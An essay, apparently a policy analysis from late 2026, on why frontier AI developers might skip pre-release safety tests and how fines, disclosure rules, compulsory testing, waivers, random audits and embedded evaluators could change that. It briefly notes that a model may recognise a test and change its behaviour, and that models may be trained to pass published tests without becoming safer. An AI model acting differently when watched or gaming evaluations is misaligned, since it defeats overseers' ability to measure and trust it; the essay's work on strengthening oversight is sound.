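Drug studies stay useful for much longer than AI tests. A six-month rat study from 2003 means much the same as one from 2013, so researchers could use decades of records to decide which warning signs matter. But a benchmark that predicted the results of a biology exercise for last year's models may not do so for models trained in a new way. An AI model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour, a problem that rat studies don't have.

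The drug evidence therefore supports skipping a test more strongly for a close sibling than for a new leading model. Model B resembles the second or third drug of a known type, for which earlier results are a useful but imprecise guide. A model more capable than any before it is like a drug with a new target, for which regulators rightly wanted stronger evidence and usually couldn't agree that the study was unnecessary.

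Reviewers also have much less time before an AI model is released. While trials in patients continue, a drug company can ask regulators to let it skip a two-year rat study, and if it asks early enough, a refusal need not delay the drug. An AI developer may finish its tests only a few weeks before launch. Even with expert staff, the AI Office then has to review the developer's reasons after the product is on sale, much as ECHA reviews a dossier.

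## When does it pay a developer to skip a test?

Just before a launch, a missing test can hold up sales of a finished product. A developer that cares only about its own profit gains by skipping the test if

C + D > pF + L + T.

The left side is what the developer saves by skipping the test. C is the cost of the test, such as experts' fees, staff time and computing, and D is the profit the developer would lose while the release waits. The right side is what it risks. F is the penalty for skipping the test, and p is the probability that somebody discovers the omission and an authority punishes it. L is the extra compensation the developer should expect to pay because it did not test, and T is the expected cost of losing the trust of customers, investors and staff.

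L and T include only what skipping the test changes. If the test would have missed the fault that caused an accident, skipping it adds little to L. Harm to the public counts only to the extent that the developer pays for it, so skipping a test can be profitable for the developer and still be bad for everyone else.

C is usually small for a large company. At $300 an hour, the 500 or so hours of expert time in Anthropic's two biology scenarios would cost about $150,000. Writing up the results takes more work. Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that system cards take substantial effort before a release, effort the company could have spent on gaining a commercial advantage.

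D can be much larger, but it depends partly on planning. A test that runs alongside other preparations delays nothing. A developer faces a delay if it starts the test late, if the test takes longer than expected, or if the test has to wait for the final version of the model.

### A fine against a four-week delay

The example below uses Anthropic's size because the company has published its accounts. The other numbers are illustrative, and the example does not imply that Anthropic skipped a test. In May 2026 the company said its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. That fits the $11.56 billion it later reported for the second quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

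Suppose a missing test would delay a release by 28 days, which is the 20 business days that the EU Code's drafters considered appropriate for most evaluations. Suppose also that the delay would cost the developer 5 percent of its revenue in that period. The cost is then

$47 billion × 28/365 × 0.05 ≈ $180 million.

California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, less than the cost of four hours of delay. Even if detection were certain, that fine would not outweigh the gain from skipping the test. A fine of 3 percent of $47 billion would be $1.41 billion, so a 13 percent chance of paying it would be enough to make skipping unprofitable.

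Several things have to happen before a developer pays a fine. If there is a 50 percent chance that someone notices the skipped test, a 50 percent chance that the European Commission can then prove a breach, and a 50 percent chance that it then imposes the maximum fine, p is only 12.5 percent. At that probability, skipping the test would still just about pay.

The EU's maximum fine also depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which matters a lot for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). Three percent of that is about $138 million. With 2025 as the base year, skipping the test would pay even if the developer were certain to receive the maximum fine.

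The 5 percent is an assumption, but it can be roughly checked against the company's growth. Revenue grew by 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 45 percent in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If new releases caused all of this growth and a delay stopped it for 28 days, the company would lose about 6 percent of its revenue for those 28 days at the slower rate and 13 percent at the faster one. The loss would probably be much lower for a small sibling such as Model B, because most customers would keep using Model A. It might be higher for a new flagship, because sales would also start from a lower level after the delay.

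The last three columns give the chance of paying each fine that would make skipping unprofitable, if the developer considers nothing else.

| Revenue lost during the delay | Cost of the delay | Fine of $1 million | 3% of 2025 turnover ($138 million) | 3% of $47 billion ($1.41 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $36 million | Never enough | 26% | 3% |
| 5% | $180 million | Never enough | Never enough | 13% |
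| 13% | $469 million | Never enough | Never enough | 33% |

A developer's lost profit can be smaller than its lost revenue, because it may avoid some costs when it loses sales. Computing and infrastructure used up 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If the company could avoid those costs on the lost sales, its loss would shrink from $180 million to $81 million, and a 59 percent chance of the $138 million fine would outweigh it. But Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing whether or not customers use it, so the loss is probably closer to $180 million.

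The maximum fine depends on the preceding year's turnover, so a later decision can take present sales into account. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. If the Commission decides in 2027 and treats 2026 as the preceding year, the maximum fine will be at least $1 billion, and an 18 percent chance of paying it would outweigh the $180 million. A slow investigation can therefore cost a growing company more than a quick one, although managers may not worry much about a fine that is years away.

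The rule is also harsher on a company that earns most of its money outside AI. If a developer belongs to a company with $300 billion in turnover, mostly from advertising, the maximum fine is $9 billion. A 2 percent chance of paying that fine has an expected cost of $180 million, the same as the cost of the delay.

### What a market ban adds

The Commission can also withdraw a model from the EU market. A ban costs the developer current sales, so last year's turnover does not limit the loss. Suppose the EU accounts for 20 percent of the $47 billion, and the banned model for half of that. A 28-day ban would then cost about $360 million. Together with the $138 million fine, this would make skipping unprofitable at a 36 percent chance of punishment. The fine alone would not do so even if punishment were certain. A six-month ban would cost $2.35 billion, and a 7 percent chance of punishment would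 then be enough.

These figures assume that none of the customers switch to the developer's other models. If half the lost sales moved to Model A, the developer would need to expect a 14 percent chance of the six-month ban and the fine for the test to be worth running.

The shorter ban seems more likely for a missing test, because the developer could run the test while the model was off the market and then ask to bring it back. The Commission would have good reason to hesitate before banning a model that many European businesses used every day. A ban is therefore probably less likely when it would cost the developer more, and a developer with a popular product may count on that.

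### Compensation that nobody could pay

Liability works least well where the possible harm is greatest, which is where it should matter most. A company cannot pay more than it has, and insurance may not cover the rest. Anthropic told investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

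Suppose that skipping a test raises the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. The expected harm is $1 billion, far more than the $180 million cost of delay, so the developer ought to run the test. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose no more than that. Their expected loss is only $100 million, which is less than the cost of delay, so they profit from skipping the test.

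A developer can afford the damages for smaller accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, so it has a better reason to test for them. But much depends on whether courts consider it negligent not to test. If they don't, a developer that finds a fault and releases the model anyway is in a worse legal position than one that never tested. A claimant could more easily argue negligence if the developer's safety framework had promised the test.

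### How much trust is worth

Losing customers could cost Anthropic more than a fine. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). At annual revenue of $47 billion, those five are worth an average of $2.35 billion each per year. If skipping a test added 8 percentage points to the chance of losing one of them for a year, the expected loss would exceed the cost of the delay.

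However, customers who can leave easily may also leave for a rival's better model, which makes it more expensive for a developer to delay a release for testing. They may also care little about some tests. A bank that uses Model B to write software would want to know whether the model leaks data. But it bears hardly any of the risk that a stranger will use Model B to plan a biological attack, so it has little commercial reason to reward the developer for a good result on a biology test.

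### Why silence is not always bad news

Even customers who care about a test can react to its absence only if they notice it. In the early 1980s, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. Suppose 120 developers have all tested their models, their risk scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers prefer low scores. If no developer publishes its score, customers assume an average of 50, so every developer with a score below 50 gains by publishing. The silent developers now average 75, which gives those between 50 and 75 a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and it seems to make a legal duty to publish unnecessary.

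Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop early when customers do not know whether every developer has a result to publish. Suppose 30 of the 120 developers have not tested, and outsiders cannot tell which ones. The untested models have an average risk of 50. The 30 tested developers with risk scores above 67 average 83, so if they also stay silent, the silent group averages 67. A developer with a score of 60 does better by publishing, but one with a score of 80 does better by staying silent, because customers will assume its risk is about 67.

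A third of the tested developers can therefore hide their results indefinitely. If 99 percent of developers had tested, only those with scores above about 91 could hide them. So customers would learn a good deal from knowing whether a developer had tested, even without the result. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the public at first had only the companies' statements that they had tested.

The economist Hotz and a co-author also found that sellers may withhold information about quality even when publishing it costs nothing, because better-informed customers may compare products more closely and force prices down. Even a firm with a good product may therefore prefer to say little about it. This could apply to AI developers that sell similar models at falling prices, though their customers already compare the models on many public benchmarks.

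Sellers who choose their own tests may also avoid ones that give detailed results. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) concludes that simple pass/fail tests are then likely to dominate the market. A developer would have a similar reason to report only that a model stayed below its danger threshold, not by how much. The paper adds that a planner could give buyers better information by raising the standard a product must meet to pass.

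*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) studies companies that investors can sue for hiding bad news. The threat of lawsuits also makes silence a better sign to investors, so the companies voluntarily publish less good news. The paper still concludes that stricter law could be an efficient way to get information to investors. This reasoning could apply to a listed AI developer that hides a bad test result, but it is less helpful when the developer has no result to hide.

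### When a duty to publish discourages testing

A law could require developers to publish test results they would otherwise hide, but this can make them less willing to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

Suppose a developer thinks Model B is equally likely to be safe or risky. The developer would earn $100 million if customers knew the model was safe, $40 million if they knew it was risky, and $70 million if they thought both equally likely. A test costs $10 million and would show for certain whether the model is safe or risky.

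If the developer has to publish whatever it finds, it earns either $100 million or $40 million when it tests, depending on the result. That averages $70 million, or $60 million after subtracting the cost of the test. If it skips the test, it has nothing to publish. Customers understand this and do not hold its silence against it, so it earns $70 million, which is $10 million more than it would earn on average by testing.

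Now suppose that publishing is voluntary and customers cannot tell whether the developer has tested. If customers don't treat silence as a bad sign, a developer that tests can publish a good result and earn $100 million, or hide a bad one and earn $70 million. That averages $85 million, or $75 million after the cost of the test, which is more than the $70 million it would earn without testing. But customers will work this out and begin to treat silence as a sign of a bad result. A developer that publishes nothing will then earn only $40 million, so it has even more reason to test.

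| Rule and customers' reaction | Developer tests | Developer does not test |
|---|---|---|
| It must publish any result | $60 million | $70 million |
| It may stay silent, and customers see nothing suspicious in that | $75 million | $70 million |
| It may stay silent, and customers suspect the worst | $60 million | $40 million |

In this example the developer prefers the duty to publish because it ends up with $70 million under that rule and $60 million under the voluntary rule. But the developer learns nothing under the duty to publish, and customers learn whether the model is safe only under the voluntary rule.

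The result is less clear-cut if some developers face much higher testing costs. A developer whose test cost more than $30 million would not run it under either rule. When a developer published no results, customers could then not tell whether it had skipped the test or was withholding bad results. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) analyse this more realistic case, in which firms have different costs, in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. They conclude that either rule can be better for society, because a duty to publish makes firms reveal everything they know but also leads them to learn less.

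In their model, information is useful only because it helps customers decide whether to buy. But an AI developer can also respond to a bad result by adding safeguards or holding the AI system back. A hidden result may therefore still do some good, and a rule that discourages testing can do more harm than their model implies. However, a voluntary rule mostly gives the public more good news, and safety depends more on finding out about bad results.

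Polinsky and Shavell found the same trade-off when firms pay only for harm they caused through carelessness. If firms must pay for all harm however careful they were, customers can count on compensation and no longer need to know the risk, so the choice of publication rule makes no difference. This result is little help with catastrophic AI risks, because most victims of a biological attack would never have been the developer's customers, and the developer might be unable to pay them.

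The discouraging effect disappears if the government can dictate what firms find out. In practice, regulators know too little to do this perfectly. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American mattress makers, who must test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

California's rule is close to the one that worries these economists, because large developers must publish summaries of their test results but can choose which tests to run. This gives them a reason to run fewer tests, as well as to promise fewer. The EU's Code gives developers less freedom to skip tests, though they may still choose one that is unlikely to find anything.

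Despite the incentive to skip tests, developers have still published unwelcome findings, such as the monitoring results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. They need to know what their models can do for many reasons besides pleasing customers. The incentive is probably strongest for an expensive extra test that nobody outside the company expects.

### The pressure to release

Anthropic's finances suggest why delaying a release is expensive. More than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. A delay would not cost Anthropic that whole share, because customers would keep using older models for a while, but a new model has only a short time to earn most of its money. If that time is six months, a 28-day delay uses up about 15 percent of it, unless rivals are late as well.

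The company told investors that new releases drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and in a sample week in July 2026 it received 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development. A safety team that needs more computing power shortly before a launch has to compete with teams whose work brings in revenue, though the 6 percent figure doesn't show whether the company skipped any tests.

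Rivals' releases can also give a developer a reason to skip a test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 soon afterwards to keep pace with OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). Bloomberg Businessweek recounts that in February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei that, without the right safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone create bioweapons. The model was days from release, and competitors were hurrying out their own. A company that hears of a concern this late has to choose between an expensive delay and a hurried check.

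### The delays developers accepted in 2026

Developers nevertheless accepted some delays in 2026 that hurt them commercially. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In September, OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

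On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. If this delays the release by six weeks and costs 5 percent of revenue, Anthropic would lose about $390 million, based on its third-quarter sales. The cost may be lower because smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

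Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution. The shares had fallen the week before, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, and Tech Trenches reports that index funds had to buy the stock on the day of the announcement. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, so part of the news was already public.

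Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company released its other products on schedule. Anthropic could get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, so it probably did delay something, but outsiders cannot check by how much. A developer also gets public credit for a delay it announces, but few people would hear about it if it quietly waited for a biology test. Concern for its reputation may therefore lead it to favor caution that people can see.

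Staff may be a more dependable influence, because they know which tests the company skipped. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rival companies became interested in the practice once candidates mentioned it when turning them down. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a good dynamic but suspects that some candidates give this reason to fit in. Anthropic's revenue per employee was more than $6.6 million over the year to September, so the delay's $180 million cost equals a year's average revenue from only 27 people. The company would not lose that average amount each time someone left, but a few senior researchers could still make skipping a test very expensive by resigning over it.

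Developers used most of these delays to deal with known problems or raise general security standards. The delays show that developers sometimes give up money for safety, but not that one would hold back a finished model for four weeks to run a test it expected to pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was downplaying its willingness to bear real costs for safety when addressing investors. He also took the prospectus to mean that most of the slowdown Amodei wanted would have to be industry-wide.

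That position makes sense under the inequality, since much of D is business lost to rivals that do not wait. American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, so a 28-day delay can change which of them has the best model on sale. If every developer had to wait for the same test, the loss might fall from 5 percent of revenue to 1 percent, or $36 million. A 26 percent chance of even the small fine based on 2025 turnover would then make skipping unprofitable.

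## What could replace or tighten the right to explain?

When every developer must run the same test before release, none falls behind a rival by waiting for the results. This is one of the better arguments for replacing the right to explain with compulsory testing. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now ask Congress for some form of compulsory testing.

### Making every test compulsory

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and other major national security risks. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton,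 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the government should be able to block a model's release, or even its training and use inside the company, if it poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure so that they could not block models arbitrarily or in secret.

Anthropic had already released a legislative proposal on testing in June, alongside an earlier essay by Amodei. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it also covered automated research that could speed up the other dangers, and Amodei compared the tests to the inspections aircraft must pass.

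Aviation also shows how hard it is to avoid exceptions. American regulators let a manufacturer certify a new version of an approved plane mainly by examining what has changed. Boeing used this route for the 737 MAX, and regulators did not fully understand a new flight-control program that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A developer that wants lighter testing for Model B because it resembles Model A is asking for similar treatment, and someone would again have to notice which changes matter.

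Mowshowitz points out that the major developers already test their models and bring in outsiders. He doubts that either testing or auditing has real consequences, and wants Anthropic to explain how a law could add them. The power to block a release is part of an answer, but someone still has to decide which results justify blocking one.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California uses, to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. They would also have to hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. Nobody could release a covered system unless its developer met these requirements.

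The bill allows no waivers, but it sets no pass mark, so a developer whose model did badly would get a formal report on the risks and could then release the model anyway. It also does not define what counts as taking part. If a developer only has to enrol and supply what the department requests, Model B could go on sale before anyone had tested it.

The penalty is at least $1 million for each day of a violation. A four-week delay might cost a developer of Anthropic's size about $180 million, so the minimum fine would exceed that only after 180 days. A court could impose a larger fine. The developer would also be breaking a direct prohibition, which customers and staff might take more seriously than a missing line in a system card.

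The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system, which might include licences. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), written by a supporter of the bill, favours it largely for this reason, because it would help the government understand what is happening. That seems a fair defence of a bill that sets no threshold for passing its tests. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

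Some other proposals also stop short of compulsory testing. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office and signed in August by four other Democratic senators, argues that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models requires a statute. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put* describes the letter as a call to make testing permanent, which Congress could do while keeping testing voluntary. The senators mainly complained that the administration was restricting models unpredictably, not that developers were skipping tests.

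In September, senators were negotiating a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws. Such a duty would keep the right to explain, but would give the commerce secretary the power to demand the explanation and act on it. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations went further, asking for government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and the preservation of strong state laws.

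OpenAI also wants national rules that include testing standards and independent assessments, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so some bill may well pass. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto it.

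### China's assessment before launch

China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI already require a company that offers a public service capable of influencing public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

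Hundreds of services have gone through this process, so a duty to test before launch can work on a large scale. Clear pass marks help because a company can tell in advance whether it is ready. However, the test mostly covers what a model says, including about politics, and a company can run the assessment itself. A model that reliably refuses dangerous biology questions could do well even if it could help plan an attack once someone removed its safeguards. Model B might pass in a few days, and the authorities would still not know what an expert biology exercise would have found.

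### Objections to fixed tests

White House officials have argued that any fixed rule will quickly go out of date. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. This is an exaggeration, but a new model did beat AISI's hardest network much sooner than the institute had predicted. The usual remedy is to set the question in law, such as whether a model can help a trained person make a pathogen, and let an agency choose the test and replace it when it stops being informative. The agency then needs enough staff to keep its tests current.

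Developers may also train their models to pass the tests. If the questions are public, a model can learn the answers, or learn to refuse only those questions, without becoming safer. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides for classified tests and blind assessments. A fairly small set of secret questions can expose such training. If a model gives acceptable answers to 90 percent of 100 published questions and 70 percent of 100 equally hard secret ones, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The agency must keep replacing the secret questions, since each use gives the developer a chance to see them.

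The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that the ability to check AI systems is growing more slowly than what the systems can do. Taylor, who set up the US government's testing centre and now runs an AI company, recommends public, standardized testing tools. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework omits steps that its evaluations and audits depend on.

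When evaluators are scarce, excusing the siblings of flagship models can improve the tests of the most dangerous models. Suppose four qualified teams can each run one four-week biology exercise at a time, for a total of 52 a year. If ten developers each release eight models a year, a rule without exceptions would require 80 exercises, and models would wait in a queue or get hurried tests. If only two of each developer's eight models are new flagships and the other six are excused as siblings, the teams need to run just 20 exercises and can spend more time on each.

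Large firms might also gain a barrier against their rivals. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, said in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that American developers are losing business to cheaper Chinese models and want barriers that they can define themselves. The cost of the tests would probably not keep rivals out, because training a model with 10^26 operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, while a biology exercise costs $150,000. Access to evaluators could matter more, because a large company can book the best teams for months ahead. A law could reduce this advantage by having the agency assign the teams and by keeping developers off the committee that chooses the tests.

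Desai also objects that nobody can enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities until there is an agreed way to measure them, and says Amodei concedes that the measures are still being developed. This is a good objection to an automatic ban above a set score, but a weaker one to compulsory testing, since running the tests is how the measures would improve.

### Testing by consent

For now the US government relies on voluntary testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models under agreements with developers and signed more of these agreements in May 2026. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before their planned release to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. By early August the White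 House had reportedly written a framework for these tests, but it had not disclosed the contents.

On 4 August, officials told developers at a closed meeting that they would not test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Reuters attributes this to two people familiar with the discussions. The exclusion covers Chinese models as well as American ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

The practical case for this decision is that Chinese developers were unlikely to submit their models, and testing only American open-weight models might put those at a disadvantage. But a developer cannot recall parameters that people have already downloaded, so finding a danger before release matters more for open-weight models than for any others. The government also does not need consent to test them after release. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, and it could do the same with any other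 open-weight model.

Officials can omit tests too. In this decision, they excluded a whole category of models without publishing their reasons. A rule that requires developers to explain their omissions should probably require the same of the testing agency.

Developers' consent has not been entirely free either. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. A developer under such pressure may agree to a test it could formally refuse. The public does not learn what the government asked for or what would have satisfied it.

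Voluntary testing lets a small agency learn how to test before it has to defend its methods in court, and developers who cooperate may share more than a law could require. It works worst with developers that are in a hurry or have something to hide. At a Senate hearing, Blumenthal made a similar point about the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge, saying that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on strengthening the June order, argues that high-stakes AI needs verifiable evidence and not just faith in institutions.

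### When principles should give way to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) offers a way to decide how much freedom developers should have. A principle might require AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour would best achieve its aim, but they are more expensive to enforce because somebody has to judge each case.

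The paper recommends starting with principles for the most advanced models and probably moving towards rules over time. It assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. As these assumptions become less true, the case for rules gets stronger. Some requirements can move to rules before others, since the right level of detail can differ between them.

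As of late 2026, the assumptions no longer hold equally for every test. Automated cyber tests are cheap, repeatable and familiar to several institutions, so a rule could require one before every major release. Tests for loss of control are much less settled, and OpenAI still describes most of its tiers for that risk as exploratory. A law that fixed a protocol for these tests now might make developers spend time on a poor test.

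The paper also says that regulators must closely oversee how developers apply the principles and urgently build up their own capacity. Defenders of the right to explain sometimes leave out this half of the argument. If nobody enforces a principle, the developer gains freedom without the regulator gaining any understanding in return. A government that cannot afford specialists to read the justifications has a reason to move to fixed rules sooner, even if they are fairly crude.

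### A short core of compulsory tests

A law could make a few tests compulsory and let developers skip the rest if they explain why. It might require one test for each main danger, such as an automated biology test with the model's refusals removed, an attack on a simulated network, and a set of tasks in which an agent encounters a prohibition. Amodei's proposals already limit compulsory testing to a short list of risks, though they don't limit it to cheap tests.

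A test belongs in the core if it is inexpensive, most developers already know how to run it, and a bad result would clearly call for more work. A run on AISI's network costs a few hundred dollars, so a developer would need an unusual reason to skip it. The expert biology exercise is a poor candidate for the core when the model is a smaller member of a family, because it takes so much time from experts, who are scarce. But it could be compulsory for any model that scores above a set level on the automated biology test.

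The developer of Model B would then have to run the automated test and could still give reasons for skipping the exercise. Those reasons would be easier to judge, because the reviewer would have results for Model B itself and would know that the developer had removed the refusals.

Companies may treat the core tests as all that anyone can expect of them. A customer or a court might then regard a developer that ran three inexpensive tests as careful, even if its own safety framework called for eight. The law could reduce this problem by stating that passing the core tests is not proof of safety, as the EU's Code does about compliance with the Code. To keep the core short, an agency would also need to review the list at least once a year and drop a test whenever it adds one.

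### Asking permission for each omission

Under prior approval, a developer would still give its reasons for skipping a test, but it could not skip the test until reviewers approved the waiver. This has worked reasonably well for drugs, where specialists receive few requests and know what evidence to look for. The main difficulty in AI is urgency, since a developer that needs to release a corrected model during an attack cannot wait two weeks for a committee to decide.

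annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a procedure for such cases. The post concerns models that a company wants to use internally. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version and then test it for a minimum period, at first ten days and perhaps eventually 90, before its staff could use it for anything except safety work. In an emergency the auditor could authorize the early use of one named version, but only to respond to a specific incident. A higher body would then confirm or revoke the authorization.

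The same procedure would work for public releases. The waiver covers one version and one purpose, so the developer could not use an attack on Model A as a reason to release Model B untested. Requiring someone else to quickly confirm each emergency also makes it harder for a friendly auditor to declare emergencies routinely.

For ordinary requests, the law has to specify what happens if the reviewer does not answer. Suppose an office receives 15 requests a month, three of them bad, and can read only ten. If it picks the ten at random, the five it does not read will include one bad request on average. If silence means approval, the developer who made that request skips a test it should have run. If silence means refusal, all five developers run the test, four of them unnecessarily. If each test is a $150,000 biology exercise, those four would cost $600,000, plus whatever the developers lose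 by waiting.

Given the possible harm, refusing unanswered requests by default seems better for a new flagship. For minor models in the same family, the harm from delays might outweigh the benefit. Both defaults create bad incentives. If silence means approval, a developer gains by sending many long requests shortly before a holiday. If silence means refusal, an understaffed office can do nothing and blame the developers for the delay. A two-week deadline, with a public count of the requests that expired unread, would at least let legislators see when the office needed more staff.

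### Published reasons and random audits

Countries that do not want an approval system could still improve the explanations. A developer could publish a short notice for each test it skips, naming the test, the model, the reason, and the date the reason lapses. In the notice for Model B, the developer might explain that it skipped the expert biology exercise because of a comparison with Model A, and give both sets of scores. That reason might lapse after six months, or as soon as Model B gets new tools. By then, the developer would have to run the exercise, publish new reasons, or withdraw the model.

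The end date is the most important part, because British companies repeated weak explanations for years when nothing made them reconsider. Developers who worry that such notices would help attackers or rivals could send sensitive details to the regulator alone. A more serious problem is that developers could renew their reasons indefinitely with stock phrases, so a rule might allow only one renewal without new evidence.

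Random audits would give developers a reason to write honestly. Each time a developer claimed that it could skip a test, the regulator would draw lots, with a one-in-five chance that the developer would have to arrange the test anyway. If the regulator drew lots when the developer filed its reasons, the test could be finished before release. A four-week test would then add an average delay of 5.6 days per filing. A developer that asked to skip the test for five sibling models would have a 67 percent chance of having to run it at least once, rising to 89 percent for ten.

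The draw would also give regulators test results for a random sample of the models whose developers had argued against testing, which they could compare with the developers' predictions. No other design provides this evidence cheaply. Developers selected for testing would complain of bad luck, with some justification, since a rival with a worse argument might escape testing. A regulator could compensate them by paying for the tests from a fee on all developers.

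### Evaluators inside the company

Someone who works at the company can learn about a skipped test before anybody has written a justification for it. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators roughly the access employees have. The evaluators could come from the government or from licensed private organizations, and he suggests bank supervision as a model for the rules. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, quotes him arguing that without such access the public can hardly trust what AI companies say about their safety.

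An embedded evaluator could attend the meeting where staff decided to give Model B a quiz, and hear whether anyone mentioned the launch date. The evaluator would also know the release schedule months ahead, so the developer could not easily claim it had no time to find an outside tester. One team could follow a whole family of models, which would help it notice a series of small increases in capability.

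Mowshowitz welcomes the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI, but thinks the evaluators have so far not had the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Confidentiality rules and penalties for leaks could make companies more willing to share, but these measures should not stop an evaluator from telling a regulator that a test did not take place.

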